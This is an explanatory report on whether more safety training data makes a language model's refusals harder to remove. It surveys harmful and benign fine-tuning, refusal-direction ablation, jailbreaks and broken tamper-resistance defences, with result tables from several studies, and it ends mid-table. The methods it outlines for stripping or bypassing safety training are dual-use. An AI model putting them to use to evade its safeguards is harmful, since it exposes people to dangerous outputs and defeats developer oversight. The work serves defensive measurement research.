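# Does the amount of safety training data predict how hard alignment is to remove?

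## How safety training is added to a language model and how it is lost

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Every large developer of chat assistants does some of it, because a model trained only on internet text will often answer harmful requests, such as how to defraud a pensioner, as fluently as harmless ones. People can undo safety training by training the model further or editing its internals, or bypass it with the right prompt. Developers can respond by adding more safety examples, or more varied ones, but it is not obvious whether that makes the training harder to undo.

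### From raw text to an assistant that refuses

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Development starts with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective text and another 50 or 100 billion that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text. It has learned a good deal about weapons and fraud, and next-token prediction does not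 in itself favour refusing over answering.

Post-training covers everything the developer does after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts together with the answers they want. They then make those answers more likely by adjusting the weights θ to minimize −Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ), where xᵢ is a prompt and aᵢ the wanted answer. In many recipes, preference training comes next. Each prompt has two answers, one marked as better, and the training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or a second model trained on human ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a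 survey by more than 100 experts, reinforcement learning from human feedback is the principal method for making models helpful and harmless.

Safety examples can be used in any of these stages. The simplest kind pairs a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a stranger's email account, with a refusal. In preference training, the refusal is labeled as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the grader gives compliant replies lower scores. Developers also create their own attacks and train the model to handle them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this practice, called adversarial training, as almost ubiquitous among state-of-the-art models.

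An assistant trained only on refusals would refuse too much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers addressed this by mixing adversarial prompts with borderline prompts, which resemble harmful requests but deserve a proper answer, in both supervised and preference training. They found that their model with 8 billion weights needed a higher proportion of safety data than the one with 70 billion to behave comparably well. The amount of safety data needed therefore varies between models, even before anyone tries to undo the training.

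Few developers publish how much safety data they use, but the open projects do. For the 65-billion-weight model in *LLM360 K2* (2025), six annotators wrote about 1,200 seed prompts, and the team added another 50,000 attack prompts across more than 120 categories, along with public datasets. The Olmo 3 assistant had more safety data. The tables in Ettinger and colleagues add up to 110,295 safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning and 26,671 in preference training, while the reinforcement learning that followed drew on chat, mathematics and code. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reused the supervised mixture to train their own models and, in *Alignment Pretraining*, put its safety portion at 150,000 examples, so counts of the same data differ.

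By either count, this is a lot of training in refusal, but it is a small part of the model's total training. The Olmo team reports that safety prompts made up about 5% of the supervised mixture. Tice and colleagues used a version of that mixture with some multiple-choice questions added. Their two passes through it came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in Olmo 3's pretraining.

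### Three ways to lose it

The first way to remove safety training is more fine-tuning. Training with the formula above raises the probability of whatever answers the trainer supplies, so it works as well with harmful answers as with refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a few examples could be enough. They fine-tuned two models that were current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 prohibited categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness scores below are the share of answers that received the worst rating.

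| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The models largely stopped refusing test instructions that did not overlap with the training examples, so they had not just memorised ten bad answers. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

Benign fine-tuning, on ordinary data with no harmful content, can also weaken safety training. In the same work, Qi and colleagues found that after a single pass through a popular set of general instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting score is higher than in the table because the model's standing instructions were different.) They offered two possible explanations. The new training may overwrite the old,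 an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, or there may be an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training for one reduces the other.

Fine-tuning on benign data does not always make a model more harmful. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama 2 model only on labelling film reviews barely changed its harmfulness, though the experimenters had chosen gentle training settings partly to achieve this. When the data included harmful examples, the model got worse at reproducing the safe answers from its safety training and better at predicting harmful answers it had never seen. Its accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, so a customer who checked only that task would not notice the damage.

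Measurement is also a problem, because automatic judges may record some incoherent text as harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples from newer Llama models. In some, ordinary fine-tuning turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, but in others the fine-tuned model produced incoherent text that an automatic judge could not classify reliably.

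The second way needs no further training. Researchers can record a model's internal state as it processes harmful prompts and harmless ones, then average each set of recordings. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. Removing one or more such directions from the model suppresses its refusals. This technique is called refusal ablation or, among hobbyists, abliteration. Researchers have developed defences against it, such as the one in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026).

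The third way is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might rephrase the request or break it into smaller steps that each look innocent. The model and its safety training are unchanged, but the training did not cover this input. Developers collect successful jailbreaks and train against them, and attackers find new ones. Models have improved as a result, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. One public effort gathered more than 60,000 jailbreaks that worked against leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

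Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access. Any user can try a jailbreak. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload a dataset, which the provider uses to train a private copy of the model, but cannot ablate anything without access to the weights. In their survey, Huang and colleagues think that people who upload harmful examples usually do so by accident, because they did not or could not inspect their data. They also note that providers usually do not repeat the safety training after each customer's job, because it is expensive and may spoil the customization the customer paid for.

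OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The company also scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, the subject of the best-known result in this area, for shutdown in October 2026.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all three methods on it, in private and for as long as they like, and the developer cannot recall the release. A company that serves its own model can add filters around it to catch what the training misses, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. The only refusals left are then those trained into the weights, so the durability of safety training matters most for open-weight models.

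### A hundred thousand examples against ten

One published recipe uses more than 100,000 safety examples, while training on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo stop refusing almost all the harmful requests it had previously refused. The problem is not limited to older models. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt had weakened the safeguards of 15 language models, though it said it was not claiming that current alignment strategies are ineffective.

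Comparing the hundred thousand safety examples with the ten harmful ones is imprecise because they come from different models. The hundred thousand were used to train Olmo 3, while the ten were used to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which no comparable count is public. The harmful examples also all pushed the weights in the same direction, whereas Olmo's safety prompts were about one in twenty of a mixture that mostly rewarded helping. The number of examples needed for an attack also varies by model. After ten examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat received the worst rating on only half of the test instructions, and it took fifty to raise that to 80%. Its safety training was harder to undo than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but these results cannot show whether data was the reason.

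Qi and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in only one experiment, where they mixed safety examples into the harmful fine-tuning set. With 100 harmful examples and no safe ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness score was 91.8%. Adding 10 safe examples lowered it to 72.1%, 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and 100 lowered it to 23.0%. More safety data helped, mostly within the first 50 examples, but the score never returned to the model's original 1.8%. A provider that controls the fine-tuning run can add safety examples this way, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control later fine-tuning and has to hope that examples used months earlier will have the same effect.

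Researchers have two explanations for why safety training is so easy to remove. The first is that it is a thin layer. On this view, pretraining gives the model the ability to answer harmful requests, and post-training leaves that ability intact and adds a habit of not using it. Qi and colleagues interpret their own results this way, suggesting that current methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model", and Huang and colleagues call safety alignment a "delicate veil". Accounts differ on where the layer is, such as in the first few words of an answer or in a few internal directions. If any of them is right, more data may not make safety training much more durable. Additional refusal examples would teach the same shallow habit, so they might extend it to more kinds of request without making it much harder to remove.

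The second view is that safe behaviour can be built into the whole model, and that it seems shallow in today's models because developers add it late. Tice and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on text that included about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behave well. Those models chose the misaligned option less often in written scenarios, and the difference remained after every model had gone through the same post-training. This suggests that early data can shape behaviour in ways that later training does not erase, although choosing well in a scenario is different from refusing a harmful request. Developers can also remove data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering harmful material from the training data as promising, because it can make open-weight models more resistant to tampering, apparently since a model that never learned about a dangerous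 subject has little to reveal once it stops refusing. If this view is right, the amount of safety data could matter a great deal, provided that developers add it early enough and in enough different forms that safe behaviour is not a separate layer that can be removed.

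## What "amount of safety data" and "hard to remove" mean

A developer who has 10,000 safety examples and wants 20,000 could write new requests, reword the old ones, collect a second answer to each, or train on the same set twice. Each option doubles the amount of safety data in some sense, but there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. "Hard to remove" is also ambiguous, because a model's alignment may withstand one attack for a long time but fail immediately under another.

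### What to count

Most published figures count examples, but a large number of examples can contain few distinct requests. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used 2,000 test items on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), made from only 55 questions, each asked by many invented users. A training set built that way would have far fewer distinct requests than examples.

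Examples also differ in length. In one experiment, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful and benign conversations. When 20% of the conversations were harmful, harmful answers made up only 7% of the tokens the models learned to produce, because the benign conversations were longer. Safety data may also make up a smaller share of tokens than of examples, since a refusal is often a sentence or two and a helpful answer can run to a page. Safety prompts were about 5% of Olmo 3's supervised mixture, but their share of the tokens could be quite different.

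Repeated passes over the same data add training without adding new text. Their effect is uncertain even in benign fine-tuning, where one might expect more passes to do more damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier team saw harmfulness fall slightly between one pass and five, while another saw it rise. In the paper's own experiments, harmfulness rose or stayed level.

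Safety data can vary in topic or in wording. Ten thousand differently phrased requests for help with fraud might teach a model to recognise fraud in any phrasing but teach it nothing about poisons. A model trained on one plainly worded request for each of many topics might miss requests on those same topics when they are phrased differently.

The share of safety data in the whole mixture can change while the number of safety examples stays the same. If the Olmo team had doubled only the helpful examples, the safety share would have roughly halved. The stage of training matters too, and researchers can easily confuse it with volume. One percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text would be 59 billion tokens, about fifteen times as many as Tice and colleagues used in their entire supervised fine-tuning. If safety documents work better in pretraining, that might be because they come early or because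 there are so many of them. Researchers can separate these explanations only by comparing the stages with equal volumes of safety data.

### Starting safety, durability and removal cost

Let h(n) be a model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning on n harmful examples. Starting safety depends only on h(0). Durability is the safe behaviour that remains after a specified attack, so for an attack with 100 examples it is 1 − h(100). Removal effort is the smallest n at which h(n) exceeds a chosen level, such as 20%. The same definitions work if n measures training steps, compute or edits to the model's internals.

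Here are invented harmfulness scores for two models.

| Harmful examples | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | 8% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B | 2% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% |

A and B would look equally safe in a test before release. After 200 examples, B is the more durable. But ten examples are enough to make B answer more than 20% of harmful requests, whereas A needs between 50 and 100, so A has the higher removal cost. Both results reverse if we change the size of the attack and the threshold. After 50 examples, A is the more durable, and with a threshold of 50%, B has the higher removal cost, since it stays below that level even after 200 examples. A company worried about customers who upload a few bad examples by accident should prefer A. Someone worried about a determined attacker might slightly prefer B, though it still answers nearly half of the harmful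 requests after 200 examples.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue in *TamperTest* that researchers should track safety throughout an attack, because most tests look only at the start and the end. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if they end up in the same state. Their measure multiplies safety by general capability at each step t and adds up the results over the attack: ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt. In their tests, safety is the error rate on questions about dangerous biology, so a model too damaged to answer anything would look very safe. Multiplying by capability corrects for this. A model with a defence called TAR scored high on safety throughout but ranked last of eleven because it had lost most of its general ability.

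The area under a curve still depends on where the attack stops. In the invented example, A's harmfulness averages 22% over the first 100 examples and B's averages 32%, but over all 200, A's averages 51% and B's averages 37%.

How hard alignment is to remove also depends on the easiest method available to an attacker, which makes it difficult to measure. A successful attack shows that removal takes no more effort than the attacker spent, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack was not enough. According to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, researchers generally measure resistance as the number of harmful fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, which covers one family of attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises this practice, arguing that people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal states with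 much less effort.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares measuring the durability of safeguards to rating household safes. One common rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. A durability figure for a language model needs equivalent details about the attack, including the content of the attack data as well as its size. For example, when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to a set of ordinary questions, the resulting model was much less harmful than when they used human answers to the same questions.

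### A model that resists ablation but not fine-tuning

Hardness does not seem to be a single property. The probe-training study includes a model that resisted one kind of removal unusually well but not another.

The researchers began with two models that would comply with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct after refusal ablation, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer had not trained it to refuse. They used 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers to fit probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether the text it is producing is harmful. Each model then answered new prompts, and training adjusted its weights until the probes scored its internal states as harmless. To protect the model's other abilities, the researchers also penalised the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the new model and the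 original on ordinary requests.

The method failed with fixed probes. The internal states moved to the side that the probes labelled harmless, but the answers stayed harmful. When the researchers updated the probes after every step, the answers changed, but the models still almost never refused. The retrained Llama answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled text.

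The researchers then attacked the resulting models, using 40 harmful requests and a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The table compares Meta's original Llama model with the version trained against 16 continuously updated probes.

| Attack | Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
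| Fine-tuning on 400 conversations, 20% harmful | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 |

Ablation made the original model much less safe but barely affected the probe-trained one. Benign fine-tuning made the probe-trained model much less safe and barely affected the original. When the fine-tuning data included some harmful conversations, neither model stayed safe, though the probe-trained one was somewhat less harmful.

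The resistance to ablation makes sense, because ablation removes a mechanism for refusing and the probe-trained models hardly refused at all. The resistance also depended on how the researchers updated the probes during training. Across the four versions with continuously updated probes, ablation changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.07. When the researchers instead refitted the probes from scratch at every step, ablation made three of the four versions more harmful by 0.18 to 0.22.

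The failure under benign fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that probe training made only a small change to a model that had already lost its refusals, and that further training overrode this change. If so, the weakness may come from the starting model, and probe training on top of ordinary safety training might hold up better. With only 40 requests, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but a rise from 0.09 to 0.83 is far too large to be noise. The two models therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of how hard their alignment is to remove.

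### What would count as predicting

The weakest useful kind of prediction is a correlation across released models. If models with more safety data tended to keep their refusals longer, a buyer could use the amount of data as a rough guide. The buyer could not conclude that the data caused this, because developers who collect more of it may also have larger models and better training methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares older and newer releases from the same model families, but a new release can change the architecture, the data and the training method together. Young called removal harder when more refusal was left after a fixed search budget, which is a measure of durability. An attacker with a larger budget might find the same model easy. Young also adjusted for how often each original model refused, since a newer model may keep more refusals just because it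 started with more.

To find a causal effect, researchers have to keep the training recipe fixed and change only the data, as Hsiung and colleagues did with the size of the safety dataset. The probe-training study includes a small comparison like this, though it tested jailbreaks and not removal. The researchers gave two models ordinary preference training with either 750 or 5,000 pairs of answers. On Mistral, the larger set lowered the harmfulness score from 0.15 to 0.11 on plain requests, and from 0.66 to 0.27 against a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. A test of plain requests alone would have missed most of the benefit. On the ablated Llama, the larger set brought no benefit on either test, so a causal effect may hold for one starting model and not another.

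The most demanding kind of prediction is a law that gives the right number for an untested case. Canale proposes laws of this form for the "alignment burden", the amount of a given resource that a given training method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a safety target. Researchers could measure it by the number of failures that testers find, by the data or compute needed to reach the target, or by the general ability the model loses. For each type of risk, the proposed law is B(N) = aN^α, where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants to be measured. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the burden's share of it is proportional to N^(α−1), which shrinks as models grow if α is below 1 and grows without limit if α is above 1.

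Canale preregistered two studies, publishing the analysis plan before looking at the results. The first reanalysed public data on text classifiers with about 8 million to 2.6 billion weights. The computing needed to reduce the success rate of attacks on a spam filter to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights. The second study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights to correct particular faults. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences, such as wanting power. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value was above or below 1. A test with a planted backdoor was also inconclusive.

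These exponents are for computing. In the Qwen study, the computing needed per example is proportional to model size, so the exponent for the number of examples is exactly one lower. For risky preferences it is −0.52, which means a model ten times as large needs about three times the computing but less than a third of the examples. The claim that "larger models need more safety training" is therefore true only if training is measured by computing rather than by number of examples.

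A repeat on the newer Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion weights, also gave exponents below 1 for false answers and risky preferences, but there are good reasons not to extrapolate the exponents. The larger Qwen2.5 models started with fewer false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting error rate instead of a fixed rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The 0.09 differs from −0.05 because this check used a simpler stopping rule. The Qwen3 result for risky preferences depended heavily on the smallest model.

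The curves also steepened with size. For false answers, the exponent was 0.63 among models with at least 7 billion weights, compared with −0.05 across the whole range. Canale proves that a curve must steepen this way whenever the burden is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. In 100N^0.2 + N^1.2, for example, the first term is a hundred times the second when N is near 1, so the sum grows roughly as N^0.2. Beyond N = 100 the second term is larger, and growth approaches N^1.2. Someone who measured only small models would therefore greatly underestimate the burden for large ones.

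Even a perfect law of this type would describe the effort needed to install safety, and the effort needed to remove it could follow a different pattern. A large model that needs few examples to learn to behave well might also need few to learn to behave badly. For harmful fine-tuning, Canale suggests measuring the data needed to restore safety after an attack, which measures repair rather than removal. A law for removal would have to relate the effort of removal, R, to the amount of safety data, D, with the recipe fixed, perhaps as R = cD^γ. If γ were 1, doubling the data would double the effort an attacker needs, and if it were close to 0, the extra data would make almost no difference. None of Canale's experiments estimates γ.

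### How far to trust the numbers

All these measures depend on deciding which answers are harmful, and the automatic judges that usually do this disagree with each other. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight of them on the same 1,040 responses to one type of jailbreak. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model under attack. The judges agreed on most responses, which were obvious refusals. They disagreed on 112, including 39 of the 48 that people had labelled as successful attacks.

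The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a rating as harmful. With one judge that gave ratings from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when every rating of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Qi, Zeng and colleagues counted only the highest rating in their 2023 fine-tuning experiments, so their harmfulness scores are not comparable with scores that use a lower cutoff.

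Using more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) measured agreement among seven judges at a κ of about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The disagreements were systematic because some judges look for compliance with the request and others look for content on a list of forbidden topics. A majority vote would therefore partly depend on how many judges of each type the researchers picked.

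Attacks can also change a model's writing in ways that confuse a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers from attacked models that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, and human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases. Four other judges did little better than chance, on average, at separating the truly harmful answers from the rest. The sample was difficult because it excluded every answer the first judge had considered safe. Still, a judge's error rate may change as an attack proceeds, so part of an apparent loss of safety could come from the judge becoming less accurate.

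Training is partly random. Fraser and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning runs five times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 in one run and 0.82 in another. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful for every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt. But if a study trained one model on a small safety dataset and another on a large one, and their scores differed by 0.09, the difference could be due to chance.

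Small changes to an attack can make a much larger difference. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) introduced TAR and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested a version meant to keep a model from answering questions about dangerous biology. Before any attack, the model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. In the original evaluation, two of three fine-tuning attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. They reran each of the three attacks five times with different random seeds. In the best run of each attack, the model scored more than 60%, close to its score before TAR.

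They found the same weakness in another defence, RepNoise, whose developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In some settings, shuffling the training data and repeating the attack a few times made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. Fine-tuning on just 100 benign examples also undid much of the protection. Switching to a standard training program made attacks on both defences more reliable. For an earlier version of TAR, putting the test questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers raised the score from about 25% to over 45% without any training.

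The TAR paper reports a good average result across 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same method on the same dataset with different settings. An attacker can try several settings and keep the one that works best, so TAR's worst result is a better measure of how hard alignment is to remove than its average.

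## How much safety training survives later fine-tuning as the dataset grows

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether more safety data makes safety training last longer, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 base models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, to follow instructions, using 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 7,774 safety examples. Each safety example paired a different harmful prompt with the reply of Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 chat model, typically a refusal.

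They then fine-tuned the resulting models on one of four datasets. Pure Bad contains 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from Qi and colleagues. List contains 100 harmless requests for lists, which the researchers selected because such examples damage safety unusually badly. Alpaca (52,000 general instructions) and SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries) are ordinary training data. The table gives harmfulness scores for models whose 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples were a random sample of the full set. These scores are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who used a different judge.

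| Model | Later fine-tuning | No safety data | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 7B | Pure Bad | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 7B | List | 79.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| 7B | Alpaca | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| 7B | SAMSum | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B | None | 71.0% | 28.7% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| 13B | Pure Bad | 82.3% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |
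| 13B | List | 77.3% | 73.7% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| 13B | Alpaca | 49.7% | 59.3% | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| 13B | SAMSum | 85.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 53.3% |

### Sixty points before fine-tuning, eleven after

Before any later fine-tuning, the full safety set lowers the 7B model's score by 60 points, from 63.3% to 3.3%. After fine-tuning on Pure Bad, the model scores 64.0% with the full set and 75.3% with no safety data, so less than a fifth of the benefit is left. The difference is 9 points after List. After ordinary fine-tuning, it is 23 points for Alpaca and 26 for SAMSum, or roughly 40% of the original benefit.

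The first thousand safety examples provide most of the starting safety, but very little of it survives later fine-tuning. They lower the 7B model's starting score by 42 points, yet after fine-tuning on Pure Bad or Alpaca, that model is about as harmful as one with no safety data. The other 6,774 examples lower the starting score by another 18 points, but they also lower the score after fine-tuning by 12 points for Pure Bad, 24 for Alpaca and 19 for SAMSum. The 13B model follows the same pattern.

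A developer who looked only at starting safety might therefore stop collecting data too early. For the 13B model, going from 5,000 to 7,774 examples lowers the starting score only from 11.3% to 9.0%, but it lowers the score after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 76.3% to 53.3%.

The collapse is also fast. Hsiung and colleagues took the 7B model trained with 1,000 safety examples and fine-tuned it on Pure Bad. Its score rose from 21.7% to 70.3% within five training steps, a single pass through the 100 harmful examples, and reached 78.0% after ten. They tracked scores during fine-tuning only for the 1,000-example models, so we can't tell whether a larger safety set delays the collapse or just lowers the final score.

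### Where the trend breaks

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 13B models with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples were more harmful than the one with none. This is partly because the fine-tuning made the model with no safety data safer, lowering its harmfulness score from 71.0% to 49.7%. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, filtered safety-related examples out of Alpaca before using it. If Hsiung and colleagues left them in, fine-tuning may have taught the model some refusals. That would explain the low score without safety data, but not why adding 1,000 safety examples made the model more harmful.

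Some of the smaller differences could easily be noise. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 test prompts. With that many prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 3 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points. Randomness in training adds more uncertainty. The 10-point reversal after Alpaca is probably real, but the 3-point difference between 5,000 examples and the full set after Pure Bad on the 7B model is very weak evidence.

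Hsiung and colleagues also tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models and a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba. This table shows how many points higher or lower the harmfulness score was with the full safety set than with no safety data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pure Bad | After List | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −60.0 | −11.3 | −9.3 | −23.0 | −26.0 |
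| Llama 2 13B | −62.0 | −9.0 | −9.7 | −11.7 | −31.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −49.7 | +1.3 | −3.7 | −10.7 | −3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −53.0 | +3.3 | −13.3 | −15.3 | −32.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −57.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −17.7 |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca or SAMSum, every model was safer if it had received the full safety set, though sometimes only slightly. After fine-tuning on Pure Bad, only the two Llama 2 models were safer with the full set. More safety data seems to protect fairly reliably against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but a hundred harmful examples can eliminate the benefit completely.

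After fine-tuning on Pure Bad, Gemma 2 9B scored 89.7% with the full safety set but only 52.7% with 1,000 random examples. Two other versions, with differently chosen sets of 1,000, scored 54.0% and 48.7%, so one lucky run can't explain the gap. I don't know why the smaller sets did so much better, and no other model showed a similar result.

### What an attacker has to spend

Perin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with preference training, using between 22,500 and 65,600 pairs of answers to train four versions of Llama 2 7B. All four started with an attack success rate of 0% or 1% on 100 harmful prompts, so testing them before release would not have revealed a difference. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the rates were 53%, 32%, 36% and 15%, from the smallest preference dataset to the largest. The size of the effect is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives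 33% and 47% for the smallest dataset and 11% for the largest.

More safety data helped against some kinds of fine-tuning but not others. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the success rate fell from 69% with the smallest safety set to 32% with the largest. After a ten-example attack designed to make the model obedient, it rose from 69% to 84%, averaged over three runs. For a Mistral model, the larger set did worse than the smaller one after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems (22% against 12%) but better after Alpaca (69% against 80%).

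Extra data also means extra training. Perin and colleagues made three passes through each dataset, so training on the largest set updated the weights almost three times as often as training on the smallest. They also made safety training more durable without new data. Their method adds α · Proj(ΔW) to the weights, a multiple of the strongest components of ΔW, the change made by safety training. With the same 65,600 pairs, this lowered the success rate after Pure Bad from 63% to 9%. Results against the obedience attack varied widely, with success rates of 12%, 38% and 77% in three runs. Still, the Pure Bad result suggests that durability depends on how training changes the weights as well as on how many examples it uses.

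*Booster* (2024) allows a comparison between 500 and 5,000 safety examples for two training methods, under attacks of several sizes. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal states during safety training, so that the model learns to answer safely despite the disturbance. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step would help it learn harmful answers. The columns below give the number of later fine-tuning examples, a tenth of them harmful.

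| Method and safety examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, 500 | 27.7% | 60.2% | 72.2% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Vaccine, 5,000 | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Booster, 500 | 12.2% | 26.6% | 47.5% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Booster, 5,000 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

With Vaccine, ten times as much safety data lowers the score by 32 points when there are 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but by only 2 when there are 2,500. With Booster, the benefit grows to 34 points at 2,000 examples before it shrinks.

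The number of fine-tuning examples needed to remove alignment gives a steadier answer. If we draw straight lines between the measured points, the Vaccine model reaches a harmfulness score of 50% after about 840 examples with the small safety set and 1,430 with the large one. The Booster model reaches it after about 1,560 and 2,470. With ten times the safety data, the attack therefore needs about 1.7 times as many examples for Vaccine and 1.6 times as many for Booster. In the formula R = cD^γ, where R is the number of examples needed and D is the amount of safety data, γ is about 0.2, so doubling the safety data would raise R by roughly 15%.

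A newer experiment suggests a somewhat higher value. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 alignment examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, of which a varying number were harmful. Not all the alignment examples were refusals, because they included helpful answers to harmless prompts.

| Alignment examples | 0 harmful | 100 harmful | 300 harmful | 500 harmful |
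|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 22.8% | 61.7% | 71.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |

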